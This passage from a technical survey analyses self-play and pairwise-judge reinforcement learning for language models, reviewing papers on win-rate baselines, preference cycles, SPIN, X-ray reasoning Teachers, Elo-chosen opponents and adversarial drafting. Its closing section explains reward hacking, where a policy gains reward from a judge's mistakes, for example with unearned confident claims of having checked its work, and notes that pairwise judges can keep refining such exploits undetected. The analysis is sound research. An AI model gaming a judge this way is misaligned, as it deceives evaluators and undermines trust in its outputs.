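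Quality starts at 30 decibels. Suppose the next three attempts all respect the size limit:

| Attempt | Quality | Average before | Reward | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 30.00 | +1 | 35.40 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 35.40 | −1 | 35.04 |
| 3 | 35.2 | 35.04 | +1 | 35.18 |

The third attempt wins although it is worse than the first. Because the rule weights the latest result so heavily, the agent wins roughly whenever it beats its previous attempt, and a bad attempt makes the next win easier. A reward of +1 therefore shows improvement over recent performance, not over the best so far.

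On 3,062 test clips, MuZero-RC needed 4.72% less data than the standard VP9 encoder for the same picture quality. A variant that was also rewarded for saving data needed 6.28% less. MuZero-RC exceeded the size limit on 20% of clips, compared with 64% for the standard encoder. The 4.72% saving was measured with the same quality measure used in the reward. On VMAF, a measure designed to reflect human perception, the saving was only 0.53%. The method also has to encode each video several times at each size limit before the average is a useful baseline, so the computation required grows with the size of the training set.

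### Playing against a past policy

A past score records how well an agent did, but not the moves it made. Pirnay and colleagues therefore had their agent, GAZ Play-to-Plan, compete move by move with an earlier version of its policy. Both players start from the same problem, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, and take turns extending their own solutions. A network takes the two partial solutions as input and predicts which player will finish with the better one. The learning player uses these predictions to search ahead, while the past policy moves without searching. The current policy replaces the past one only when it gets a better total score on a fixed set of problems, so a run of bad attempts does not weaken the baseline.

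Pirnay and colleagues prove that subtracting the past policy's score preserves policy improvements. The score is a baseline in the first sense, since the past policy's expected score doesn't depend on what the learner does. They then reward only the sign of the difference, because small differences late in training are hard to predict. The proof doesn't cover this step, which turns the past policy into an opponent. The sign can favour a different behaviour than the full difference would, as the example of the safe and risky strategies shows.

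They also tested a version that competes only with the past policy's final score. The figures below show how much worse each agent's solutions were than the best known. The agents that did not compete against a past policy had twice the search budget.

| Opponent | Tour of 20 cities | Tour of 100 cities | 15 jobs on 15 machines | 30 jobs on 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58% | 27.15% | 29.0% | 34.4% |
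| Past policy's score | 0.83% | 44.43% | 17.8% | 222.1% |
| Past policy, move by move | 0.17% | 3.16% | 18.4% | 30.6% |

On the larger problems, competing with the past policy gave the best results, and competing with a score was worse than having no opponent. These results come from single training runs, but the past policy also did better in repeated runs on three of the smaller problem types.

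The result doesn't carry over directly to language models. A judge receives both traces, but the policy gets only the reward, not its earlier version's trace.

### A win rate of one half

For reasoning traces, a win rate can replace a past score. Let P(y ≻ μ) be the probability that the judge prefers trace y to a trace sampled from the snapshot μ, with ties counting as half. Averaging P(y ≻ μ) over traces sampled from the policy π gives the policy's win rate, P(π ≻ μ).

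The scores of two opponents sum to 1, so for two identical copies

$$P(\pi \succ \pi) = 1 - P(\pi \succ \pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\pi \succ \pi) = \tfrac12$$

A model's average win rate against itself is 1/2 at any level of quality, as is the average win rate within a group, provided the judge's position bias averages out. The natural advantage of a trace is therefore its win rate minus 1/2. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) subtract this 1/2, which reduces noise without a second network to predict the baseline.

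The update follows from differentiating the win rate while keeping the snapshot fixed:

$$\nabla P(\pi \succ \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(P(y \succ \mu) - \tfrac12\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\Big]$$

When the snapshot μ is taken, it is identical to the policy π and the advantages average zero, so the update favours traces that beat the policy's typical output. μ must stay fixed because if both copies changed together, the win rate would stay at 1/2 and its derivative would be zero.

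Suppose a policy writes good, middling and poor traces with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the judge always prefers the better one. A good trace ties with other good traces and beats the rest, so its win rate against the snapshot is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. After some training, the policy's probabilities are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and its average win rate against the same snapshot has risen to 0.74.

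| Trace | Win rate against old snapshot | Minus 0.5 | Minus 0.74 | Win rate against new snapshot, minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| Middling | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.19 | −0.275 |
| Poor | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.59 | −0.475 |

Subtracting 0.5 is no longer ideal because the policy now wins most of its comparisons, so the update raises the probability of nearly every sampled trace. Subtracting 0.74 restores the balance between raising and lowering probabilities without changing the expected update. GRPO makes this correction automatically by subtracting the group's average reward.

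Taking a new snapshot, by contrast, changes the reward. The gap between good and middling traces grows from 0.35 to 0.475, while the gap between middling and poor ones shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20. The judge hasn't changed, but the policy now competes against good traces more often and poor ones rarely, so the reward depends more on distinctions near the policy's current level. Without a new snapshot, the old one would eventually become too easy to beat, as fixed reference responses can.

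When the snapshot is taken, comparing traces within a group gives the same expected update as comparing them with the snapshot's traces, because both sets come from the same policy. The expected updates diverge only as further training changes the policy.

### When the newest version loses to the first

Beating each earlier version in turn does not guarantee lasting progress. Consider a judge whose preferences follow the rules of rock-paper-scissors, and three versions of a policy:

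| Version | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Version 2 wins 74.5% of comparisons against version 1, and version 3 wins the same share against version 2. But version 3 wins only 25.5% against version 1. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would see steady progress and miss that the three versions beat each other in a cycle.

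Successive versions of a model can beat each other in a cycle even if the judge ranks individual traces with perfect consistency. Suppose three versions each write three kinds of trace equally often. The first version's traces have qualities of 3, 5 and 7, the second's 1, 6 and 8, and the third's 2, 4 and 9. All three versions have an average quality of 5. If the better trace always wins, the second version beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each in five of nine pairings. But with a consistent judge, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, there is still a best kind of trace that no opponent can beat, and training can settle on it.

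Game theory offers a different goal for such cases. Instead of a policy that beats one particular opponent, Munos and colleagues look for one that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can do better by switching policies. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each move a third of the time. If one output beats all others, it always produces that output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* traces interest in this approach to preference cycles, which neither reward models nor Bradley-Terry strengths can represent.

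Such cycles can arise when people who are individually consistent disagree, and judges produce them too. When a cycle reflects a real difference in taste, a mixture of outputs may be a fair compromise. A mixture is less attractive for reasoning, because if a judge's cycle includes a trace with a subtle error, the equilibrium policy will sometimes generate that trace.

### Averages of past policies

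In the rock-paper-scissors example, the model cycles through three versions. Picking one of them at random for each prompt gives every move a probability of one third, so the average of the versions is the equilibrium.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves a general form of this. The reward is the win rate within a group, so the policy's only opponent is its current self. After T rounds, the average of all the policies is within 2R(T)/T of the equilibrium. R(T) is the total regret, which is how much more reward the best single policy would have earned over those rounds.

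The guarantee requires the regret R(T) to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that R(T)/T shrinks toward zero. Simple algorithms that keep a separate probability for each option achieve this, but no one has proved that large neural networks do. The judge's preferences must also stay fixed, and its verdict on a pair must not depend on the order of the two options.

One experiment shows how the average policy can differ from the latest one. A simulated four-legged robot learned under a cyclic preference in which each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it. During training, the robot's finishing point kept moving round a full circle. The average policy covered all directions, as the theory predicts, but at any given time the robot favoured one. The practical version of the method also returns the single policy that did best on validation data, instead of the average that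 the theorem describes.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. In each round, the model's responses compete with those of the previous round's model, and training multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its win rate. The guarantee again applies to a mixture of past policies. In practice, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with a small preference model as its judge, raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. Because GPT-4 Turbo is an outside opponent, this gain cannot come merely from each model beating the previous one without improving overall.

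A developer can instead train each new version against a mixture of all its predecessors, a method called fictitious play. In the example, a mixture of versions 1 and 2 plays rock and paper 45% of the time each. Paper wins 67.5% of the time against this mixture and scissors only 50%, so version 3 would stay with paper instead of switching to scissors and losing to version 1. In theory, it is still the mixture that converges, not the latest version. The developer would also have to store and run many large models.

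### Keeping an anchor

Munos and colleagues avoid storing past models by mixing the current policy π with a fixed reference policy μ, usually the model before this training began. The opponent is

$$\pi'(y) \propto \pi(y)^{1-\beta}\,\mu(y)^{\beta}$$

The policy plays against its current self at β = 0 and against the reference at β = 1. A separate penalty, like the one in GRPO, keeps the policy close to the reference.

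With this opponent and penalty, the latest policy converges to an equilibrium without averaging, and its distance from that equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every response, which no language model has. The equilibrium is for the game with the penalty included, so it favours responses the reference model already tends to give. One reason to accept this bias is that, as *RSPO (2025)* notes, a judge may be accurate only on responses like those of the reference policy, and unrestrained self-play can take a policy far from it.

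Munos and colleagues tried several opponents on a summarisation task, with a larger model, PaLM 2, as the evaluator. The table shows how often each trained model beat the one trained by plain self-play.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the self-play model |
|---|---|
| Mixture, β = 0.125 | 59.2% |
| Mixture, β = 0.25 | 50.4% |
| Mixture, β = 0.375 | 54.5% |
| Moving average of past parameters (two settings) | 44.5% and 36.2% |
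| Reference model only | 21.1% |

Mixing in a small share of the reference model seems to help, although the uneven results for the three mixtures suggest a good deal of noise. Averaging past parameters did not help. The theory calls for averaging the behavior of past policies, which is different from averaging the parameters of neural networks.

The last row is the most relevant to snapshots. The model trained only against the reference beat it 94.3% of the time, whereas the self-play model beat it 98.3% of the time without ever training against it directly. This is probably because an opponent the policy nearly always beats no longer provides much signal. None of the methods had individually tuned settings, so part of the difference may have other causes.

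*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removes the bias toward the reference by moving the anchor. The policy trains until it is near the equilibrium of the penalised game, then becomes the new anchor, and the process repeats. The paper proves that each new anchor is closer to an equilibrium of the original game, and that the sequence converges to one. Moving the anchor resembles taking a new snapshot, but here the penalty also holds the policy near the snapshot, and training continues until the policy settles before the snapshot is replaced. Replacing the opponent at intervals without those two conditions does not prevent cycling.

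### Competing with reference answers

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, uses an earlier version as the opponent but needs no judge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a collection of prompts and reference answers. The snapshot answers each prompt, and training treats the reference answer y as the winner and the snapshot's answer y′ as the loser. The loss, averaged over prompts, is

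$$\log\!\left(1+\exp\!\left[-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}+\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\mu(y')}\right]\right)$$

The training loss falls as the new model makes the reference answer more likely than an earlier snapshot of itself did, and the snapshot's own answer less likely. The new model then becomes the next snapshot.

Chen and colleagues prove that training cannot improve a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of the reference answers. Its answers are then indistinguishable from the reference answers, so favouring one kind over the other cannot reduce the average loss. Training can still improve any other model for some value of λ. The result assumes that the model is flexible enough to reproduce the reference distribution. In the ideal case, each round covers a fraction 1/λ of the distance to that distribution, measured in log-probabilities, so with λ = 2 each round covers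 half.

A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second added 1.3, and later gains were smaller. Training longer in the first round did not match the results of the second, which suggests that the new opponent mattered and not just the extra training. Chen and colleagues describe the reference answers as human data, but OpenAI models generated the dialogues in the collection they used, so the experiment shows a model catching up with answers from another model.

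The fixed target keeps successive versions of the model from cycling, as long as λ is large enough to prevent them from overshooting it. But because the target is fixed, the method gives the model no reason to write anything better than the reference answers. A judge can prefer a new trace to every reference answer, but then the direction of training depends on the judge's verdicts.

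## Training reasoning models against their own earlier versions

SPIN's reference answers stay fixed, but reference traces can also improve during training. Han and colleagues improve them using two models that start from the same weights. The Reasoner, which answers questions about chest X-rays, is the intended final model. The Teacher, used only during training, writes the traces that the Reasoner competes against and improves by competing with its own snapshot.

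### One round

The Teacher receives the X-ray, the question, the correct answer and the radiologist's report. It must write its reasoning as if it had only the X-ray and the question, without quoting the report or arguing backwards from the answer. The Reasoner receives only the X-ray and the question, and must give both its reasoning and an answer.

Each round starts with a snapshot of the Teacher, which writes ten reference traces for each question. The Reasoner then writes sixteen traces, and each trace's win rate against the references adjusts or replaces the answer checker's reward, as described earlier.

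The Teacher trains against the same snapshot. A trace in the wrong format gets a reward of 0. A correctly formatted trace gets 1 plus its win rate against ten snapshot traces, so one that beats seven of the ten gets 1.7. This reward doesn't require an answer checker because the Teacher already has the answer. At the end of the round, the updated Teacher becomes the next snapshot.

Only the Teacher strictly competes with itself. It starts each round identical to its opponent, so its win rate starts near one half. The Reasoner competes against a related model that has more information, and its win rate can start at any value.

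### Three rounds

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on 67,000 questions from RexVQA, a multiple-choice collection. They removed the answer options from a fifth of the questions to make them open-ended. They first trained the Reasoner on half the data with only the answer checker, then split the other half into three equal parts for the rounds of competition.

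| Stage | Opponent | New Reasoner | New Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Teacher 0 (untrained) | – | Teacher 1 |
| Round 1 | Teacher 1 | Reasoner 1 | Teacher 2 |
| Round 2 | Teacher 2 | Reasoner 2 | Teacher 3 |
| Round 3 | Teacher 3 | Reasoner 3 | – |

The Teacher's training doesn't depend on the Reasoner, so the two can train separately. With 128 questions per batch, a round lasts about 87 updates, and the judge makes about 1.8 million comparisons for the Reasoner alone. Half of the 16 GPUs computed rewards, with one running the snapshot and seven running copies of the 4-billion-parameter judge. The other eight updated the model.

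### Results on six test sets

Three alternatives started from the same partly trained Reasoner and used the same data. One continued with the checker alone. Another added a point whenever the judge, reading a single trace, found it acceptable. The third competed against the untrained Teacher throughout. A much larger Qwen model graded the final answers by majority vote over five verdicts. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the 2-billion-parameter model:

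| Training | Medical-CXR-VQA | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | MIMIC-CXR-VQA | COVID-19 | Chest X-ray PA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 31.7 | 52.9 | 13.0 | 22.6 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
| Checker only | 16.9 | 30.2 | 53.9 | 11.9 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 25.8 |
| Single-trace judge | 28.0 | 35.8 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 27.0 | 30.0 |
| Frozen Teacher | 21.7 | 40.4 | 52.4 | 20.9 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
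| Reasoner 1 | 22.5 | 41.3 | 52.4 | 20.6 | 39.4 | 34.6 | 35.1 |
| Reasoner 2 | 27.5 | 40.9 | 53.9 | 22.2 | 30.6 | 37.0 | 35.3 |
| Reasoner 3 | 31.7 | 43.2 | 50.8 | 23.9 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 |

And for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Medical-CXR-VQA | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | MIMIC-CXR-VQA | COVID-19 | Chest X-ray PA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 40.4 | 58.1 | 20.5 | 26.2 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
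| Checker only | 21.3 | 41.1 | 56.8 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 35.8 | 34.4 |
| Single-trace judge | 22.4 | 41.3 | 56.5 | 23.1 | 29.2 | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Teacher | 24.4 | 42.0 | 64.9 | 25.9 | 27.5 | 38.6 | 37.2 |
| Reasoner 1 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 61.3 | 19.8 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
| Reasoner 2 | 22.9 | 47.0 | 64.9 | 25.6 | 49.4 | 45.3 | 42.5 |
| Reasoner 3 | 23.2 | 42.4 | 60.7 | 28.0 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 39.9 |

At the smaller size, Reasoner 3 beats every alternative on five of the six sets; on SLAKE, it scores slightly below the untrained model. At the larger size, it beats every alternative on four sets, but the frozen Teacher gives better results on SLAKE and Medical-CXR-VQA.

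More rounds did not always help. The larger model's average fell by 2.6 points in the third round, with losses on four of the six sets. On the COVID-19 images, the smaller model fell from 39.4% to 30.6%, then rose to 40.4%. Judging by the scores, that set has about 530 questions, so the swing is too large to come from the choice of questions alone and reflects real differences between successive versions of the model.

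The case for refreshing the Teacher is stronger at the smaller size. There, Reasoner 3 leads the frozen-Teacher version by 4.7 points, or 3.9 without the COVID-19 set. At the larger size the lead is 2.7 points, and without the COVID-19 set it shrinks to 0.5. (Two of the untrained larger model's scores also match those of the smaller frozen-Teacher model to two decimal places, so there may be a copying error in one row.)

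Han and colleagues changed both the kind of verdict and the way it entered the reward, so the comparison with the single-trace judge doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The version that simply added the win rate to the reward is a fairer comparison. It averaged 34.3% at the smaller size, against 30.0% for the single-trace judge. But a win rate over ten comparisons can take eleven values, while an acceptability verdict can take only two, and this difference could explain much of that gap.

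### Drop, recovery and saturation

When a new snapshot replaced the old one, the win rates of both the Reasoner and the Teacher dropped, then recovered over the round. The Teacher's drop is inevitable because by the end of a round it beats its old snapshot most of the time, but it wins only half the time against a fresh copy of itself. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the opponent, and a Reasoner that wins 50% against Teacher 2 may be better than one that wins 70% against Teacher 1.

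Against the frozen Teacher, the Reasoner's win rate rose and then levelled off, while the share of groups with non-zero advantages fell. Win rates over ten references move in steps of 0.1, so once most traces beat nine or ten references, their win rates cluster at 0.9 and 1, and the method often has no clearly worse traces to put on the negative side. The share also fell with the single-trace judge. With a refreshed Teacher, it rose quickly and stayed higher than in any other version.

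### Why the opponent must be comparable in strength

An opponent can also be too strong. Han and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Reasoner on all three parts of the data against each Teacher in turn, keeping that Teacher fixed throughout:

| Fixed opponent | Reasoner's win rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 0 | Rises | 33.2% |
| Teacher 1 | Rises | 33.7% |
| Teacher 2 | Stays near zero | 27.1% |
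| Teacher 3 | Stays near zero | 27.1% |

If a trace has a 1% chance of winning each comparison, there is a 20% chance that all sixteen traces lose all ten of their comparisons. At a 0.1% chance of winning, this rises to 85%. Every trace then has a win rate of zero, which leaves only the checker's reward. This is consistent with the accuracies against Teachers 2 and 3, which are close to the 25.8% from the checker alone.

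The same Teachers were useful opponents when the Reasoner met them in order. Every Teacher sees the answer and the report, so this extra information cannot explain why Teacher 2 is much harder to beat than Teacher 1. The difference must come from what the Teacher learned to write through self-competition, which could be better reasoning or just a style that the judge prefers. Reasoner 1 had presumably learned enough of the same thing to win some comparisons against Teacher 2.

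A one-sided match removes the training signal only when winning is the reward. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a pool of models that answer the same instructions and judge one another. Training begins with opponents far apart in rating and moves toward near-equals, the reverse of what the X-ray results suggest. But one version of the method trains every model on pairs of better and worse responses, so a weak model can learn from the response that beat it. In the other version, the reward is the judges' score for a response and does not depend on beating an opponent.

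### Training a fresh student on the traces

Han and colleagues tested the quality of the traces themselves by having each of the trained 2-billion-parameter models answer the same 20,000 training questions once. They then trained a separate fresh copy of the base model to imitate each model's traces and answers, using identical settings.

| Source of the traces | Source model's average | Student's average |
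|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 25.8% | 25.6% |
| Single-trace judge | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| Frozen Teacher | 33.2% | 33.1% |
| Reasoner 3 | 37.9% | 34.6% |

The students rank in the same order as their sources, which shows that imitation can pass on most of the improvement. The comparison doesn't require a judge to decide which traces are better, because the graders look only at the students' answers.

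This test is weak evidence about the reasoning, however. The first three students score almost the same as their source models, as they would if they had simply learned to give the same answers. A more accurate source also supplies more correct answers to imitate, because Han and colleagues did not limit the test to questions that every source had answered correctly, and a student can learn a correct answer from a trace whose reasoning is wrong. The student of Reasoner 3 leads the student of the frozen-Teacher model by only 1.5 points, although their sources are 4.7 points apart.

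In the printed examples, Reasoner 3 describes the findings, summarises the evidence, rules out options and then answers, more consistently than the other models. The judge's prompt recommends nearly the same sequence. The examples therefore show that the model learned the recommended form, but not whether doing so improved its reading of the image.

### An opponent chosen by rating

A developer can also keep several opponents of different strengths and choose among them as the policy improves. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model with three other Qwen models as opponents. Every model has an Elo rating, the measure that chess federations use, which rises after a win and falls after a loss. Unexpected results move it further. The chance of meeting opponent M is

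$$p(M) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|R_{\text{policy}} - R_M|}{T}\right)$$

where R is a rating and the temperature T sets how strongly the rule favours close matches. The policy started at 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. At T = 200, these ratings give the nearest opponent about 79% of the matches and the strongest 4%. At T = 20 the nearest gets practically all of them, and at T = 2000 the three get between 28% and 38% each.

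A 14-billion-parameter judge compares each response with the chosen opponent's response, and a win earns 1. The reward is 0 whenever the policy writes over 300 words more than its opponent, to discourage padding. These are the results after 500 updates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for length, and on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10:

| Training | Win rate | Length-corrected | MT-Bench |
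|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Individual scores from a reward model | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B as only opponent | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B as only opponent | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Qwen3-8B as only opponent | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| All three, chosen by rating | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

The pool ties for the best win rate and has the best length-corrected win rate, but it leads individual scoring by only 0.6 points on the length-corrected measure. Different models produced the individual scores and the pairwise verdicts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of competition either.

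Zhao and colleagues also trained the policy against a frozen copy of its starting model. This single opponent worked about as well as a pool of larger or newer models. The policy's win rate reached 49.2%, two points lower than with the pool, and its MT-Bench score of 8.05 was the highest of any version after 500 updates. Even training against a 1.5-billion-parameter opponent raised the length-corrected win rate to 37.5% after 300 updates, although the rate fell back to 35.7% by 500.

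At T = 20 the policy ended up playing only Qwen3-8B. It reached the highest rating of the three temperature settings, about 2400, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a decline in Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B cannot have declined, because they had generated and stored the opponents' responses in advance. The MT-Bench score they cite, which fell from 8.15 to 7.86, is that of the policy trained only against Qwen3-8B. More likely, prolonged training against one opponent taught the policy to win the judge's verdicts in ways that did not carry over to AlpacaEval.

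When the judge compared two pieces of creative writing that experts had graded, it picked the one with the higher grade only 55% to 64% of the time, depending on the difference in grade. Its scores for individual pieces barely correlated with the experts' grades, so the judge was still better at comparing pieces than at scoring them.

### A rival that reads the draft

The opponents so far never see the trace they compete against. In *Agon* (Beliaev, 2026), a drafter solves a problem eight times, and a challenger writes one solution after reading each draft. The challenger sees the drafter's worked summary without the private reasoning or the final answer. An answer checker decides both results, so there is no judge. The challenger's reward, apart from a small format term, is

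$$R = 2c + c(1-d)$$

where c is 1 if the challenger is correct and d is 1 if the draft was. It gets 0 for a wrong answer, 2 for a correct one after a correct draft, and 3 for a correct one after a failed draft. The drafter gets an ordinary reward for correctness. The two swap roles at every update.

The rivals are two small sets of adjustable parameters attached to the same frozen model, Qwen3-0.6B. They differ at first only by random noise, so the opponent is closer to a twin than to an independent model. The training data were 3,000 hard mathematics problems, and this is the accuracy on 300 others:

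| Training | Passes per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 23% |
| GRPO | 1 | 30% |
| GRPO, revising its own first attempt at test time | 2 | 35% |
| Self-refinement (training on its own earlier attempt) | 2 | 32% |
| Two untrained copies reading each other | 2 | 34% |
| Draft and challenge, no bonus | 2 | 46% |
| Draft and challenge, with bonus | 2 | 61% |

The last two rows differ only in the bonus. The 15-point gap between them is well outside the uncertainty from using 300 test problems, but each version was trained only once. Beliaev also tried the trained pair in both orders on the test problems and reported the better result. The relevant comparison for a policy that answers in a single pass is between the trained drafter alone, which scored 46%, and GRPO, which scored 30%. Beliaev did not test the drafter trained without the bonus on its own, so it is unclear how much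 of this gain depends on competition.

The advantage over GRPO was 24 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 12 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. On programming problems, the smaller model scored 24% with GRPO, 29% with drafts alone and 34% with the bonus.

The bonus works only if the challengers in a group face different drafts. Suppose two of four challengers are correct. If all four face the same failed draft, the rewards are 3, 3, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the same advantages as it would for rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0. If one correct challenger faces a failed draft and the other faces a correct one, the rewards are 3, 2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. In a test with one hidden draft per group, accuracy was 32%, about the same as for GRPO. Competition scored by a judge does not have this limitation, because the judge can still rank the correct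 traces.

Beliaev describes the rival as an implicit grader of reasoning. But the drafter loses no reward when a challenger beats it, so the reward does not penalise the flaws that the challenger exploits. The bonus gives more weight to problems solved despite a bad draft, and Beliaev acknowledges that the gain may come from this difficulty weighting rather than from competition.

### A controlled negative result

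Kim (August 2026) tested the competitive component separately in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* A student model learned to draft legal arguments with citations, and its adversary, a frozen copy of itself that was refreshed periodically, attacked the drafts. The student earned a survival reward for withstanding the attack, and a program checked both sides' citations so that neither could win with invented cases. The control run had similar training and computation but no adversary or survival reward.

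Competition brought no reliable benefit:

- A bootstrap test, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, found a small difference on the main measure that was compatible with zero.
- In two pairs of runs with different random seeds, the competitive version led by 0.004 and 0.007 in F1 score.
- On 18 cases, it seemed about 29% better at keeping its score after an attack. With 29 cases the lead became a deficit of 0.007, and 28 of the 29 cases were ties.
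- A judge that did not know which model wrote which argument preferred the competitive version 28 times and the control 29 times, with 9 ties.
- A further run refreshed the adversary every round to make it stronger. The blind comparison with a non-competitive version ended 32 to 32, with 2 ties.

These tests are too small to rule out a useful effect. A result of 28 wins in 57 decided comparisons is compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 62%. The robustness test with 28 ties could hardly detect an effect, since its entire difference came from one case.

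Kim also found a fault in the reward. It measured survival by overlap with the authorities in a model answer, on the assumption that an effective attack would involve those authorities. But a good opposing lawyer cites the law for the other side, so the attack had almost no effect on the score, which in effect counted how many of the expected authorities the student had cited. Kim used the blind comparison instead for the final evaluation, but does not report retraining the competitive model with a corrected reward.

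Kim cites an earlier coding experiment, *Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026), as further evidence that competition adds little. In that experiment, the competition only ranked the four commercial models that supplied solutions. The experiment compared training a student model to imitate those solutions with training it by reinforcement learning on the same problems. Imitation reduced the number of test problems solved from four to two out of 68, and reinforcement learning raised it to six at best. Neither method trained the student to beat an opponent, so the result is not evidence about self-competition.

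### Why the results differ

The faulty reward is probably the main reason for the legal result. If attacks barely affected the score, the competitive and control models learned from nearly the same reward, so they would be expected to perform similarly. In that case, the experiment shows how easily a competitive reward can fail to measure competition, but it provides less evidence about whether competition works.

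A second possible reason is that the ordinary rewards differed in how finely they separated outputs. The legal control run already gave graded rewards for correct citations and for covering the elements of a claim, so the outputs in a group would seldom all have received the same reward. In the X-ray experiments, the checker's reward has very few levels, and nearly all the benefit of the judge came from groups where every trace had received the same reward from the checker. Beliaev's bonus also refines a reward that otherwise only distinguishes right from wrong. If this is the reason, competition helps mainly by separating outputs that would otherwise receive the same reward.

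The opponents also had different information. The legal adversary was a copy of the student, while Han and colleagues' Teacher had the radiologist's report. The judge also had the report and could check the findings in a trace against it. A Reasoner that beat the Teacher had therefore often described the image correctly, which the answer checker could not confirm. Access to the report does not explain all of the improvement, since the single-trace judge had it too and helped much less.

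### Choosing the opponent

None of these studies compared different intervals between refreshes. Han and colleagues replace the Teacher after about 87 updates, while Beliaev's rivals both change at every update. In the fixed-Teacher tests, Reasoner 1, trained against Teacher 1 on one part of the data, averaged 35.1%. Training on all three parts against the same Teacher gave 33.7%, so the extra training brought no gain. Starting with Teacher 2 left the Reasoner with almost no wins. Given these results, a sensible rule would be to refresh when the win rate levels off, in steps small enough that the policy still wins some comparisons against the new opponent. Testing each new version on a fixed set of validation questions, much as Pirnay and colleagues did, might have caught the larger Reasoner's decline in round three.

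The number of snapshots and the number of reference traces are separate choices. Using ten traces from one snapshot makes the measured win rate less noisy, though its standard error is still 0.16 for an evenly matched trace. The theoretical reason for keeping a mixture of snapshots is to stop the model from forgetting how to beat older versions, and extra traces from one snapshot don't do that. However, older opponents can dilute the training signal. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) tested this on a card game with small game-playing agents. Training against the current policy beat training against a pool of earlier versions in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 6.1 points. The training budget was limited, and a pool may help more in longer runs. Zhao and colleagues' temperature tests favour a compromise, since using all three opponents nearly equally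 gave consistently weaker results than T = 200, and concentrating on one ended in the late collapse.

Giving the opponent extra information makes it a useful reference from the start, but the developer then needs a report or worked solution for every training question. The policy may also learn to imitate conclusions it cannot reach from its own input. Han and colleagues did not train a Teacher that received only the X-ray and the question, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from self-competition and how much from the report.

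## How a model learns to exploit a fixed judge

Refreshing the snapshot gives the policy a new opponent, but the judge and its mistakes usually stay the same throughout training. The policy therefore has many thousands of chances to encounter those mistakes. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the reward but fails to improve, or even worsens, what the reward was meant to measure. Most experiments on reward hacking use pointwise judges, so their results apply only partly to pairwise judges.

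### How an exploit spreads

Reward hacking does not require intent to deceive. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are wrong, but one includes a confident remark about how carefully the result was checked. If a pointwise judge accepts that attempt and rejects the other seven, the accepted attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would. The update makes the whole output more likely, including the remark. Because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, the remark also becomes more likely on other problems, where it can be rewarded again.

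With a pointwise judge, this growth stops once nearly every output contains the exploit. The rewards within a group are then all equal, so training doesn't remove the exploit either. A pairwise judge still has to pick a winner when both outputs contain the exploit, so training can keep refining it. The average win rate stays flat, so it can't be used to detect this.

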